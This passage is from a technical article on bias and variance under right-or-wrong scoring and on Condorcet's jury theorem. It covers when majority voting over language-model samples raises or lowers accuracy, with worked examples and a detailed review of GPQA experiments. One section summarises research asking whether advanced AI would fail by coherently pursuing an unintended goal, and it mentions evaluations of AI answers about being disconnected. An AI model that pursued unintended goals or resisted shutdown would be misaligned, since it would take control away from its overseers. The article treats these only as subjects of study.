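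With more than two options, a sample that avoids a wrong mode may land on another wrong answer. Only some of the variance then reduces the error, and for a wrong-mode question the formula becomes

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not the mode})\,V$$

In general, the error rate is $B + cV$, where the coefficient $c$ is 1 if the mode is right and $-P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not the mode})$ if it is wrong. The two imaginary questions from earlier, A and B, have the same error rate but different combinations of bias and variance.

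| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias $B$ | 0 | 1 |
| Variance $V$ | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Coefficient $c$ | 1 | −0.64 |
| Error rate of one sample | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Error rate with the variance removed | 0 | 1 |

Domingos notes that variance becomes less useful as the number of options grows. If the mode is wrong and all the other answers are equally likely, a sample that differs from the mode has a one in three chance of being correct with four options, but only one in 99 with a hundred. In such cases, voting lowers accuracy less when there are many options, because a single sample would rarely have been right.

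Over a set of questions, the error rate of a single sample is the average of $B$ plus the average of $cV$. Domingos calls the second average the *net variance*. It is the variance on questions where the mode is right, minus the useful part of the variance on questions where the mode is wrong. A vote over enough independent samples returns the modal answer. This removes the net variance, so the error rate becomes the share of questions where the mode is wrong. Voting therefore lowers the error rate if the net variance is positive and raises it if the net variance is negative. On an equal mix of A and B, the net variance is 0.15, so voting lowered the error rate from 65% to 50%.

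Domingos measured these quantities on 30 standard data sets. One experiment used boosting, which trains classifiers in sequence, giving more weight to cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions in a weighted vote. Boosting decision trees reduced harmful variance by an average of 3.0 percentage points and useful variance by 0.5 points. It lowered the error rate on 21 data sets and raised it on 3.

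### Order-correct predictors

Breiman had already made the same distinction for bagging. He calls a predictor *order-correct* on a case if the category it predicts most often is also the one most likely to be true. Domingos shows that this is equivalent to having zero bias under right-or-wrong scoring.

An order-correct predictor can still be inaccurate. In Breiman's example, cases with certain features belong to class 1 with probability 0.9 and to class 2 with probability 0.1. A predictor that chooses class 1 only 60% of the time is right with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. A vote over many such predictors always chooses class 1 and is right with probability 0.90, the best possible. If the predictor chose class 1 only 40% of the time, it would be right with probability 0.42, and the vote would lower this to 0.10. Breiman warns that voting, unlike averaging numbers,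 can make poor predictors worse.

In Breiman's experiments, a vote of fifty decision trees made fewer errors than one tree on all eleven data sets, with reductions of 6% to 77%. Voting can reduce total errors even if it makes errors more likely on some individual cases.

Many predictors estimate the probability of each of two classes, then choose the one above one half. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, shows that the choice depends mainly on whether the average estimate is above or below one half. If the true class is 1, a predictor that always estimates its probability at 0.51 is inaccurate but always chooses correctly. If its estimates were always 0.49, it would always choose wrongly, and more variation around 0.49 would make some of its choices right.

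Friedman showed this with simulated data and a method that estimates the probability of a class from the $K$ most similar training examples. A large $K$ gives steadier estimates but pulls them towards the overall proportions of the classes. With 12,800 training examples and two equally common classes, the best $K$ was 7,953 and the error rate was 1.3%. When one class was three times as common as the other, the pull moved many estimates to the wrong side of one half. The best $K$ was then only 9, and the error rate was 10.5%.

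Subtracting 0.25 from all the estimates moved them back to the right side. The best $K$ rose to 4,400 and the error rate fell to 1.6%. Reducing variance worked again once the bias was corrected, but Friedman could choose the correction because he had designed the data. In practice, someone would have to estimate it from cases with known answers.

### One question scored both ways

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, and the correct answer is "yes". If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the mean answer is 0.4, so the squared bias is $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$, the variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and the expected squared error of one sample is 0.60. The error rate of one sample is also 0.60. Domingos's formula, which uses the mode, gives the same number. The mode is "no", which is wrong, and a sample differs from it with probability 0.4, so the error rate is $1 - 0.4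 = 0.60$.

The two scores separate when someone combines the samples.

| Independent samples | Expected squared error of the average | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.36 | 1 |

The average improves because it is a forecast instead of a yes-or-no answer. It gives "yes" a 40% chance of being correct, which is closer to the truth than a flat "no". It is still a bad forecast, since always answering 50% would have a squared error of only 0.25. If the user has to answer yes or no, rounding 0.4 gives "no", the same wrong answer as the vote.

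For a single sample, the squared bias of 0.36 and the variance of 0.24 add up to the error rate, and Friedman describes a decomposition by Kohavi and Wolpert that splits the error rate this way. Voting changes how often the output is "yes", which also changes the bias term, so removing the variance does not leave an error rate of 0.36. With unlimited samples, the output is always "no", the variance is 0 and the squared bias is 1.

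### How much of a language model's error is variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used bias and variance to study how AI systems fail. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by behaving inconsistently, as a "hot mess". They treat the first kind of failure as bias and the second as variance. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance over a set of questions $q_i$:

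$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

A value of 0 means the model repeats the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency. For the yes-or-no question above, the value is 0.24/0.60, or 0.4.

The researchers tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small models for an artificial task.

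| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers difficult science questions | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers general-knowledge questions | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fixes problems in real software | Code that passes every test |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about matters such as being disconnected | The option labelled as safe |
| Artificial task | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function | The lowest point |

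Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples for each question. On GPQA and MMLU, the samples came from ten prompts with different example questions, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as random sampling. Their main multiple-choice results use a score based on the probabilities given to the options, and the multi-option Brier score showed similar patterns. They did not calculate error-incoherence for right-or-wrong scoring. Under that scoring, variance sometimes adds to the error and sometimes subtracts from it, so it is not a share of the total.

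**Reasoning length.** Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions tended to be harder, so the researchers also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer samples were much more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in the two halves. The pattern was the same on SWE-bench when they split the samples by number of actions.

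This does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer when it is already going wrong. When the researchers instead raised the amount of reasoning allowed, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model can also favor one wrong answer even when its samples are inconsistent, and other experiments have found that reasoning can concentrate a model's errors.

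Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy MMLU questions their errors became more consistent with size, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. Results for Google's Gemma 3 models were similar, while Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. On the artificial task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. In the paper's small survey, one group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

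Some of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions could come from the measure itself. Under squared error, a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ and total error $1-p$, so its error-incoherence, the ratio of the two, is $p$. If the model improves from 10% to 40% on such a question, its error-incoherence quadruples because its earlier answers were more consistently wrong.

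Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They qualify this conclusion because their tasks had clear targets, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen objective.

The researchers also collected 320 responses from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 responses and compared ten separate groups of each size. Under the Brier score, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias did not change, as the formula for averages predicts. Error-incoherence therefore fell. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually cannot undo their actions and try again.

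The experiment averaged probabilities instead of taking a vote, so it does not show whether more of the final answers became correct. On both question A and question B, a single sampled answer has an expected squared error of 1.30, summed over the four options. Averaging many samples lowers this to 0.57 on A and about 0.65 on B. Error-incoherence is also similar, at 56% on A and 50% on B, but voting has opposite effects on the two questions.

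## When a majority vote settles on the wrong answer

The standard theorem about majorities, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, covers both question A, where voting helps, and question B, where it hurts. The same calculation shows when a larger group does worse, although people usually cite the theorem as a reason to trust large groups.

### The jury theorem and its reverse

A jury theorem relates the size of a group to the chance that its majority is right. In the simplest case, an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is correct. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) state Condorcet's version with two premises. Independence means that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is right. Competence means that every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half.

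If both premises hold, larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann call these conclusions growing reliability and infallibility. Infallibility follows from the law of large numbers. The share of correct votes in a very large group is almost exactly $p$, so if $p$ is above one half, the correct option almost certainly has a majority.

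To see why each addition helps, suppose $2m-1$ people have voted, so that $m$ votes make a majority, and two more people join them. The new votes can change the result only if the first vote was as close as possible. If the correct option was one vote short, two correct votes rescue it. Writing $q$ for $1-p$, this happens with probability $\binom{2m-1}{m}p^{m+1}q^m$. If the correct option was one vote ahead, two wrong votes defeat it, with probability $\binom{2m-1}{m}p^m q^{m+1}$. The difference is the change in the majority's accuracy, $P$:

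$$P_{2m+1} - P_{2m-1} = \binom{2m-1}{m}(pq)^m(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so each added pair of voters raises the majority's accuracy if $p$ is above one half and lowers it toward 0 if $p$ is below one half. If $p$ is exactly one half, adding voters doesn't change the accuracy.

For example, if $p$ is 0.4, a majority vote among three answers is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote among 65 is right about 5% of the time. If $p$ is 0.6, a majority vote among 65 answers is right about 95% of the time.

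### More than two possible answers

With more than two options, the correct answer can win even if its probability is below one half, as it does on question A. It only has to be the most probable answer, or mode. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove this by comparing the correct answer with each wrong one. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually gets the most votes. They call a question easy if that answer is correct and hard if it is wrong. Their hard questions are the wrong-mode questions, which need not look difficult to a person.

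If a single sample is right with probability $p$, unlimited voting therefore changes accuracy on the question as follows:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the modal answer is correct} \\ -p & \text{if the modal answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

(An exact tie for first place leaves the result to the tie-breaking rule.) Question A gains 65 percentage points and question B loses 35.

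Voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. On a wrong-mode question, some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, so the correct answer's probability $p$ is below one half and voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 percentage points. A gain can be almost 100 points if the correct answer is rare but every wrong answer is rarer still.

In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, GPT-4.1 mini answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 nine times. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems. On 6.6% of all problems, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote. On the other 21.8%, it never appeared in the nine samples, so a single sample would probably have been wrong too, and voting did little harm. When two answers are almost equally likely, nine samples are too few to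 be certain which one the model gives most often.

Mouzouni (2026) derives the same two limits in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, a paper about measuring how far users can trust an AI system. The paper treats the mark given to an answer (1 if acceptable, 0 if not) as an estimate of $p$. The mark of one random sample is unbiased, since its average is $p$, but its variance is $p(1-p)$. For a majority vote, the mark's variance approaches zero and its bias approaches either $1-p$ or $-p$.

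Bias here means the distance from $p$, not the error of the central answer, so it is usually present even when voting helps. Using the accuracy of a large vote to estimate the accuracy of the model's single answers would give a figure 65 points too high on A and 35 points too low on B.

The most common answer also depends on which answers count as the same. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and a model answers "0.5" with probability 0.2, "1/2" with probability 0.2, and a particular wrong number with probability 0.3. If the software compares answers as text, the wrong number wins a large vote, but if it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, the correct answer wins with a combined probability of 0.4. Mouzouni points out that merging equivalent answers can make voting help on a question where it would otherwise do harm.

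### Small votes on questions A and B

On a wrong-mode question with two options, accuracy falls with the first added pair of votes, but with more options it can rise at first. The table shows how often a vote returns the correct answer to questions A and B when the software breaks ties at random. The figures up to 11 votes are exact, and those for 101 and 401 use a normal approximation.

| Votes | Question A | Question B |
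|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 36.3% |
| 7 | 44.6% | 35.9% |
| 11 | 49.2% | 34.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 13% |
| 401 | 99% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% |

As the vote includes more answers, accuracy on B rises slightly and then falls. A small vote rarely selects either of the two rare wrong answers, which have a probability of 0.10 each, so the correct answer wins some of the votes they would have won. Only a larger vote selects the most common wrong answer, at 0.45, much more often than the correct one, at 0.35.

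For three votes there is a simple rule. If an answer has probability $c$, and two samples agree with probability $s$, the answer wins a three-way vote with probability

$$c + c(c-s)$$

Voting with three samples therefore favors any answer whose probability exceeds the chance that two samples agree. On question B that chance is 0.345, just below the correct answer's probability of 0.35. Testing B with five votes would make voting appear to help, although a large vote almost always gets the question wrong.

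### How fast a vote settles

In the two-option case, the formula for adding a pair of votes also shows how fast the vote's accuracy approaches its limit. Each added pair changes the accuracy by less than the pair before, and the ratio between successive changes approaches $4pq$. Each pair therefore multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by roughly this factor. If $p$ is 0.85, the factor is 0.51, so two more votes roughly halve the chance of a wrong result. If $p$ is 0.4, the factor is 0.96, so the accuracy approaches its limit slowly.

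*Odds Law* (2026) gives a simpler bound, which follows from a standard inequality about averages of independent variables. For $n$ votes between two options, the chance that the less probable option wins is at most

$$e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

The bound falls exponentially with the number of votes, and it is the same whether the more probable option is right or wrong. Because the distance from one half is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes needed to reach the same bound.

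The bound is conservative. For 65 votes at $p = 0.4$, it puts the correct answer's chance of winning at no more than 27%, but the actual chance is about 5%. Mouzouni uses the bound to calculate that 58 samples are enough for a vote to be right 99% of the time when $p$ is 0.7, but an exact calculation gives 31.

With more options, the speed depends on the lead of the modal answer over the runner-up. If there are $M$ possible answers and the lead is $\gamma$, a vote over $n$ samples returns the mode with probability at least

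$$1-(M-1)e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves this for votes among randomly varied models and notes that the proof also covers samples from one model.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* gives a bound for wrong-mode questions in particular. If the modal answer has probability $u$ and the correct answer has probability $v$, the vote is correct with probability at most

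$$\left[1-(\sqrt{u}-\sqrt{v})^2\right]^n$$

On B this is $0.9937^n$, or about 8% for 401 votes. Because the formula uses square roots, a 10-point lead has a larger effect when both answers are rare than when both are common.

As votes are added, the error over a set of questions can fall much more slowly than the error on any one of them. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the error over a data set follows a power law, falling in proportion to some power of the number of samples instead of exponentially. Near-ties can produce this pattern. If a set contains right-mode questions with leads spread evenly from zero upwards, averaging $e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$ over them gives an error that falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the number of votes then halves this part of the error, but the errors on wrong-mode questions remain.

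### Why huge groups are not infallible

The two premises of Condorcet's theorem are hard to justify at the same time. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion the theorem seems to imply, that a large enough electorate or jury is practically never wrong.

Independence usually fails even if the voters never speak to each other. Jurors see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, many will make the same mistake, so learning that one juror was wrong makes it more likely that the others were too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, address this with a principle from the philosophy of causation. If events do not influence each other, any correlation between them comes from their common causes and disappears once those causes are held fixed. Votes can therefore be independent given the particular case, including all its evidence and anything else that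 affects several jurors, such as the heat in the courtroom.

But holding the case fixed makes it harder to assume that jurors are competent, because a juror who is right in most trials can still be wrong most of the time in one particular kind of trial. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. A juror would probably vote to acquit only by overlooking the evidence, and a larger jury would be more likely to convict.

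They solve this by letting competence vary from one problem to the next. They replace Condorcet's second premise with a *tendency to competence*: for any $\varepsilon$, a problem on which voters are right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ is at least as likely to come up as one on which they are right with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3.

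The formula for adding two votes shows why this is enough for growing reliability. Two problems with competences of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ have the same value of $pq$ and opposite values of $2p-1$, so adding two votes raises the group's accuracy on the first problem by as much as it lowers it on the second. If the first problem comes up at least as often as the second, the group's average accuracy across the two cannot fall.

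A very large group of voters can still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), its accuracy approaches the probability that the facts of the case point voters towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. Adding voters helps the group make better use of the shared evidence, but it cannot correct that evidence when it is misleading.

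### Which premise fails for one model's samples

Suppose that a model answers a set of two-option questions and is right with probability 0.85 on 60% of them and with probability 0.40 on the other 40%. Its average accuracy is 0.67. A majority of nine votes is right 70% of the time, and this figure approaches 60% as the number of votes grows. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the average accuracy would instead give 86% for nine votes and almost 100% for a large number of votes.

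The prediction fails because samples are not independent when the question is unknown. The samples do not affect each other, but they all answer the same question, so the first result is evidence of how hard that question is. If the first sample is correct, the question is more likely to be one of the easier ones, and the probability that the next sample is correct rises from 0.67 to 0.74. If the first is wrong, the probability falls to 0.52.

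| What is held fixed | Independence | Competence above one half |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with a question drawn at random | Fails | Holds, at 0.67 |
| The model, the prompt and the question | Holds | Fails on 40% of the questions |

The second row describes what happens when a user asks the same question many times. Each answer comes from the same model and prompt, without access to the other answers. The answers share causes such as the training data and the wording of the question, and only the random draws differ. These samples are *conditionally independent*, which means that once the question and prompt are fixed, one answer gives no information about the next.

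For human juries, independence is at best an approximation. But in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out that the binomial formula holds exactly for repeated samples from a fixed output distribution. They add that on a question where $p$ is below one half, the samples can remain independent while the majority becomes increasingly likely to be wrong as more samples are drawn.

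The assumption can still fail in practice. The provider might update the model while a user is collecting samples, or the user might change the prompt. Mouzouni mentions two further possibilities, batching on the provider's servers and the use of another model to decide which answers match. If the samples have a correlation of $\rho$, then $K$ of them are worth about

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

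independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 40 samples are worth about eight. Mouzouni concludes that additional samples still reduce the variance, only more slowly, but the formula also sets a ceiling. At this correlation, even unlimited samples are worth no more than ten independent ones.

Many accounts attribute failed votes to dependence between the voters' errors, which does not explain why repeated samples from one model would settle on a wrong answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a paper about debates between several models, states that the guarantee behind majority voting no longer holds when the voters' errors are not independent. That is a reasonable diagnosis for a debate, where models read each other's answers, and errors can also be correlated between separate models.

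On a wrong-mode question, independence between samples makes the vote less accurate. Suppose there are two options and $p$ is 0.4. If all 65 samples were perfectly correlated, they would give the same answer, and the vote would be right 40% of the time, like a single sample. With independent samples, it is right only 5% of the time. Fixing the vote would require making the model more likely to give the correct answer than any other, rather than making the samples more independent.

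### A mixed set of questions

Voting raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others, so overall accuracy can change direction as the number of votes grows. Chen and colleagues study this using two kinds of question, each with two answer options. A share $\alpha$ of the questions are easy, with accuracy $p_1$ above one half, and the rest are hard, with accuracy $p_2$ below one half. The table shows the result when 60% of the questions are easy, with $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.40$ taken from one of their simulations.

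| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.709 |
| 9 | 0.994 | 0.267 | 0.703 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.670 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Accuracy over the whole set is highest with five votes. With 21 votes, it is the same as with a single sample, and with more than 21 it is lower.

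The gains on the easy questions run out first. Those questions are far from one half, so a few votes nearly settle them and there is little left to gain. The hard questions are close to one half, so they lose accuracy slowly and are still losing it long afterwards. Applying the earlier formula to both kinds of question gives the change in overall accuracy when the number of votes rises from $2m-1$ to $2m+1$:

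$$\binom{2m-1}{m}\Big[\alpha(p_1q_1)^m(2p_1-1) - (1-\alpha)(p_2q_2)^m(1-2p_2)\Big]$$

where $q_1 = 1-p_1$ and $q_2 = 1-p_2$. In the example, $p_1q_1$ is 0.1275 and $p_2q_2$ is 0.24. Raising both to higher powers shrinks the gain faster than the loss, so the loss must eventually be larger. This always happens when the easy questions are further from one half than the hard ones, or in other words when $p_1+p_2$ is greater than 1.

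Setting the bracket to zero gives the best number of votes, up to rounding:

$$K^* = \frac{2\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\!\left(\dfrac{p_2q_2}{p_1q_1}\right)}$$

For the example this is 5.2, which agrees with the table.

Accuracy rises before it falls only if enough of the questions are easy that the first added pair of votes helps. With these values of $p_1$ and $p_2$, that means more than 35%. If fewer are easy, every added pair lowers overall accuracy. The theorem in Chen and colleagues reverses this inequality, apparently because of a slip in its proof, but their simulation at 0.85 and 0.40 shows the rise and fall that the formula predicts.

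The mixed set also violates the tendency to competence. Competence is 0.40 on 40% of the questions and 0.60 on none of them, so Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem does not guarantee that larger votes will do better, even though average accuracy is above one half.

Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise. Suppose that 40% of the questions have an accuracy of 0.65 and the other 60% have an accuracy of 0.10. Overall accuracy falls from 0.320 with one vote to 0.304 with three, then rises to 0.311 with five and 0.322 with seven, and approaches 0.400 as the number of votes grows. This happens because accuracy on the hard questions approaches 0 faster than accuracy on the others approaches 1. A developer who tried three votes on this set might give up on voting too early, and one who tried five votes on the previous set might wrongly expect more votes to improve accuracy further.

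Adding samples to a majority vote steadily improves accuracy on a two-option question with $p$ above one half, but not on every question or every set of questions. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on real questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless lists as a key property of majority voting that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples, with diminishing returns after about 40.

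The formula for $K^*$ gives the best single number of votes for the whole set of questions. Someone who knew which questions were hard could do better by sampling once on those and many times on the rest. In the first example, this would give an accuracy of $0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.76$, compared with 0.711 for five votes on every question.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* tests a practical approximation that takes a few pilot samples on each question, then uses most of the remaining budget on questions where the vote is close. Without an answer key, the pilot samples can show how far ahead the leading answer is, but not whether it is correct. On 659 grade-school math problems, with a budget of about nine samples per problem, the method made 42 errors, compared with 44 when every problem got nine samples. With a budget of five per problem, its error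 rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for an even split, because the pilot samples had used up most of the budget.

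## Experiments on whether voting raises or lowers accuracy

Researchers can measure the effect of voting by the change in average accuracy over a whole test, or by the number of questions on which voting lowers accuracy. Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Suppose the correct answer is the model's most common answer on 40% of a test's questions, where it has a probability of 0.45. On the other 60%, the most common answer is wrong, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.05. A single answer is right 21% of the time and a large vote is right about 40% of the time, so voting nearly doubles the average score, but it lowers accuracy from 5% to almost zero on 60% of the questions.

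The average change in accuracy is more useful for deciding whether to use voting on many similar questions. Counting the questions that voting harms gives a loss of 1 percentage point the same weight as a loss of 45, but it can show losses that are offset in the average by gains on other questions.

### Voting on graduate-level science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Utkarsh Bahuguna, August 2026) gives the most detailed count of questions harmed by voting, meaning those on which a vote over 64 samples had a lower expected accuracy than one sample. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, at a temperature of 0.7. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics.

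| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions harmed | 112 (56.6%) | 130 (65.7%) |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Average accuracy rose because voting's gains were larger than its losses. Bahuguna calculates that Qwen would score 46.2% if it used the better of a single sample and a vote on each question. That is 12.0 points above single samples and 9.3 points above voting on everything, so voting's gains added 12.0 points to the average and its losses took away 9.3. This works out to an average loss of about 16 points on the 112 harmed questions and an average gain of about 28 points on the other 86, including a few that did not change. For Llama, the same calculation gives an average loss of 15 points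 and an average gain of 40.

Voting lowered accuracy most often in chemistry, on about two-thirds of the questions for both models. It did so least often in biology, on 37% of questions for Qwen and 42% for Llama, but the test has only 19 biology questions.

Bahuguna pre-registered the main analysis, publicly fixing the predictions before looking at the data that would test them. Bahuguna based the predictions on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. One prediction was that voting would harm accuracy on at least 33% of the test questions for each model. It did so on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

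Qwen's average accuracy on those 151 held-out questions was 31.8% with or without voting. Its whole gain on the full test therefore came from the 47 questions that Bahuguna had explored first, which happened to be easier. Voting raised Llama's accuracy on the held-out questions from 25.2% to 30.5%, although its single answers were barely better than guessing among four options.

### Why the count of harmed questions is so high

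The number of questions harmed by voting is close to what the final accuracy alone would predict. Qwen's most common answer was wrong on 125 of the 198 questions, or 63%. A vote over all the samples scores zero on such a question, so it does worse than a single sample does on average, unless the model never gives the correct answer. Voting harmed 112 questions, which implies that Qwen never gave the correct answer to about 13 of the 125. For Llama, the vote was wrong on 136 questions and harmed 130.

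If a model scores 37% after voting, up to 63% of the test questions can therefore count as harmed. The share will be near 63% if the model answers most questions correctly at least some of the time, whether voting raised its average accuracy from 20% or lowered it from 45%. The count of harmed questions mostly measures how often the vote was wrong.

It also means that a model whose votes were wrong on two-thirds of the questions was almost certain to meet the prediction of at least 33%. Pre-registration shows only that Bahuguna did not choose the threshold after seeing the results.

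Comparing a single answer to each question with the vote gives a more useful count. Voting loses a question if the single answer was right and the vote was wrong, and gains one if the reverse happened. Bahuguna's figures imply that Qwen would lose about 18 questions and gain about 24. The 18 lost questions are 9% of the test, which is within the range Yang and colleagues found for how often voting replaced a correct greedy answer.

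The high count contradicts the idea that voting is safe on every question. On a hard chemistry question, voting is more likely than not to lower Qwen's chance of being right. The expected loss is modest, though, because Qwen would probably have answered most of those questions wrongly without voting.

### Trying to vote only where it helps

Bahuguna finds that Qwen would score 48.6% and Llama 44.0% if a system could choose the best number of samples, from 1 to 64, for each question. These figures are somewhat too high because the same samples are used both to choose the number and to measure accuracy. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimates that perfect choices would add 10 to 12 percentage points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's.

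Making those choices perfectly requires the answer key. Bahuguna tested whether a simple rule, called a gate, could approximate them using only a few samples.

The first gate tested agreement among eight samples. If at least six agreed, it returned their answer; otherwise, it took a vote over 64. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 points below voting on everything. It saved computation, using an average of 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Bahuguna tried 22 versions with different settings, and none was meaningfully more accurate than a plain vote.

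Bahuguna does not explain this failure, but part of it follows from how the gate works. If six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will nearly always return the same answer, so stopping early saves samples without changing the result. On a wrong-mode question, where the most common answer is incorrect, a single sample is the better choice, but the gate never falls back on one.

Agreement among samples was also a weak predictor of correctness. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% on the other questions. At the same level of agreement, Llama's most common answer was correct 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on its other questions. Only 35 questions reached that level for Llama, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

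The second gate used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is low when the model strongly favors one. The gate drew four samples and returned their most common answer if the average entropy was low. Otherwise, it returned the most common answer among 64 samples. For both models, its accuracy on the held-out questions was within 0.1 points of that of a plain vote.

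This gate had the same limitation as the first, since both of its options were votes. It also measured the wrong thing, because its entropy score depended almost entirely on the wording of the explanation rather than on the answer. Qwen's responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, and the average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it.

Bahuguna then collected 12,672 new samples from Qwen and, looking only at the answer token, measured the margin by which the model favored the letter it chose over the next most likely letter. On 69 questions set aside for this test, in the typical sample that contradicted the majority, the model still favored its chosen letter by odds of at least 700 million to one.

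When Bahuguna pooled samples from all the questions, correct answers tended to have larger margins. The odds exceeded 22,000 to one in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. Within a single question, the difference was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.0 to 2.2). The margin therefore helps a little in finding questions that Qwen can answer, but not in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question.

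Bahuguna infers that the written reasoning has determined the answer by the time the model reaches the answer letter. The variation that voting uses would then come from which line of reasoning the model happens to write. Bahuguna did not build a gate from the margin, so a more complicated rule might still find it useful.

### Bahuguna's corrections

The first version of the paper attributed both gates' failures to a model's confidence not tracking correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this explanation after the margin results showed that confidence gives some information about correctness across questions, and that the entropy gate had barely measured confidence in the answer.

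Bahuguna also withdrew all three verdicts from a test of a method for estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. The original run had left no results file. Bahuguna repeated the analysis with 20 random seeds and required each verdict to hold in at least 16, but the three verdicts held in only 8, 14 and 14.

Other corrections had little effect on the main count. The paper described random tie-breaking, but the code broke ties alphabetically. Random tie-breaking gives between 109 and 113 harmed questions for Qwen, compared with the published 112. Three of the original 50 exploratory questions were also in the held-out set.

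Bahuguna tried to repeat the margin result on a second model but failed because 29% of the responses hit the length limit, and the remaining responses would have over-represented questions that the model could answer quickly. Bahuguna also tried three reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, but could not get enough complete answers from them within a small budget. The harm counts therefore come from two small models that do not reason at length, and the margin result comes from one.

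### GPT-3.5 and falling average accuracy

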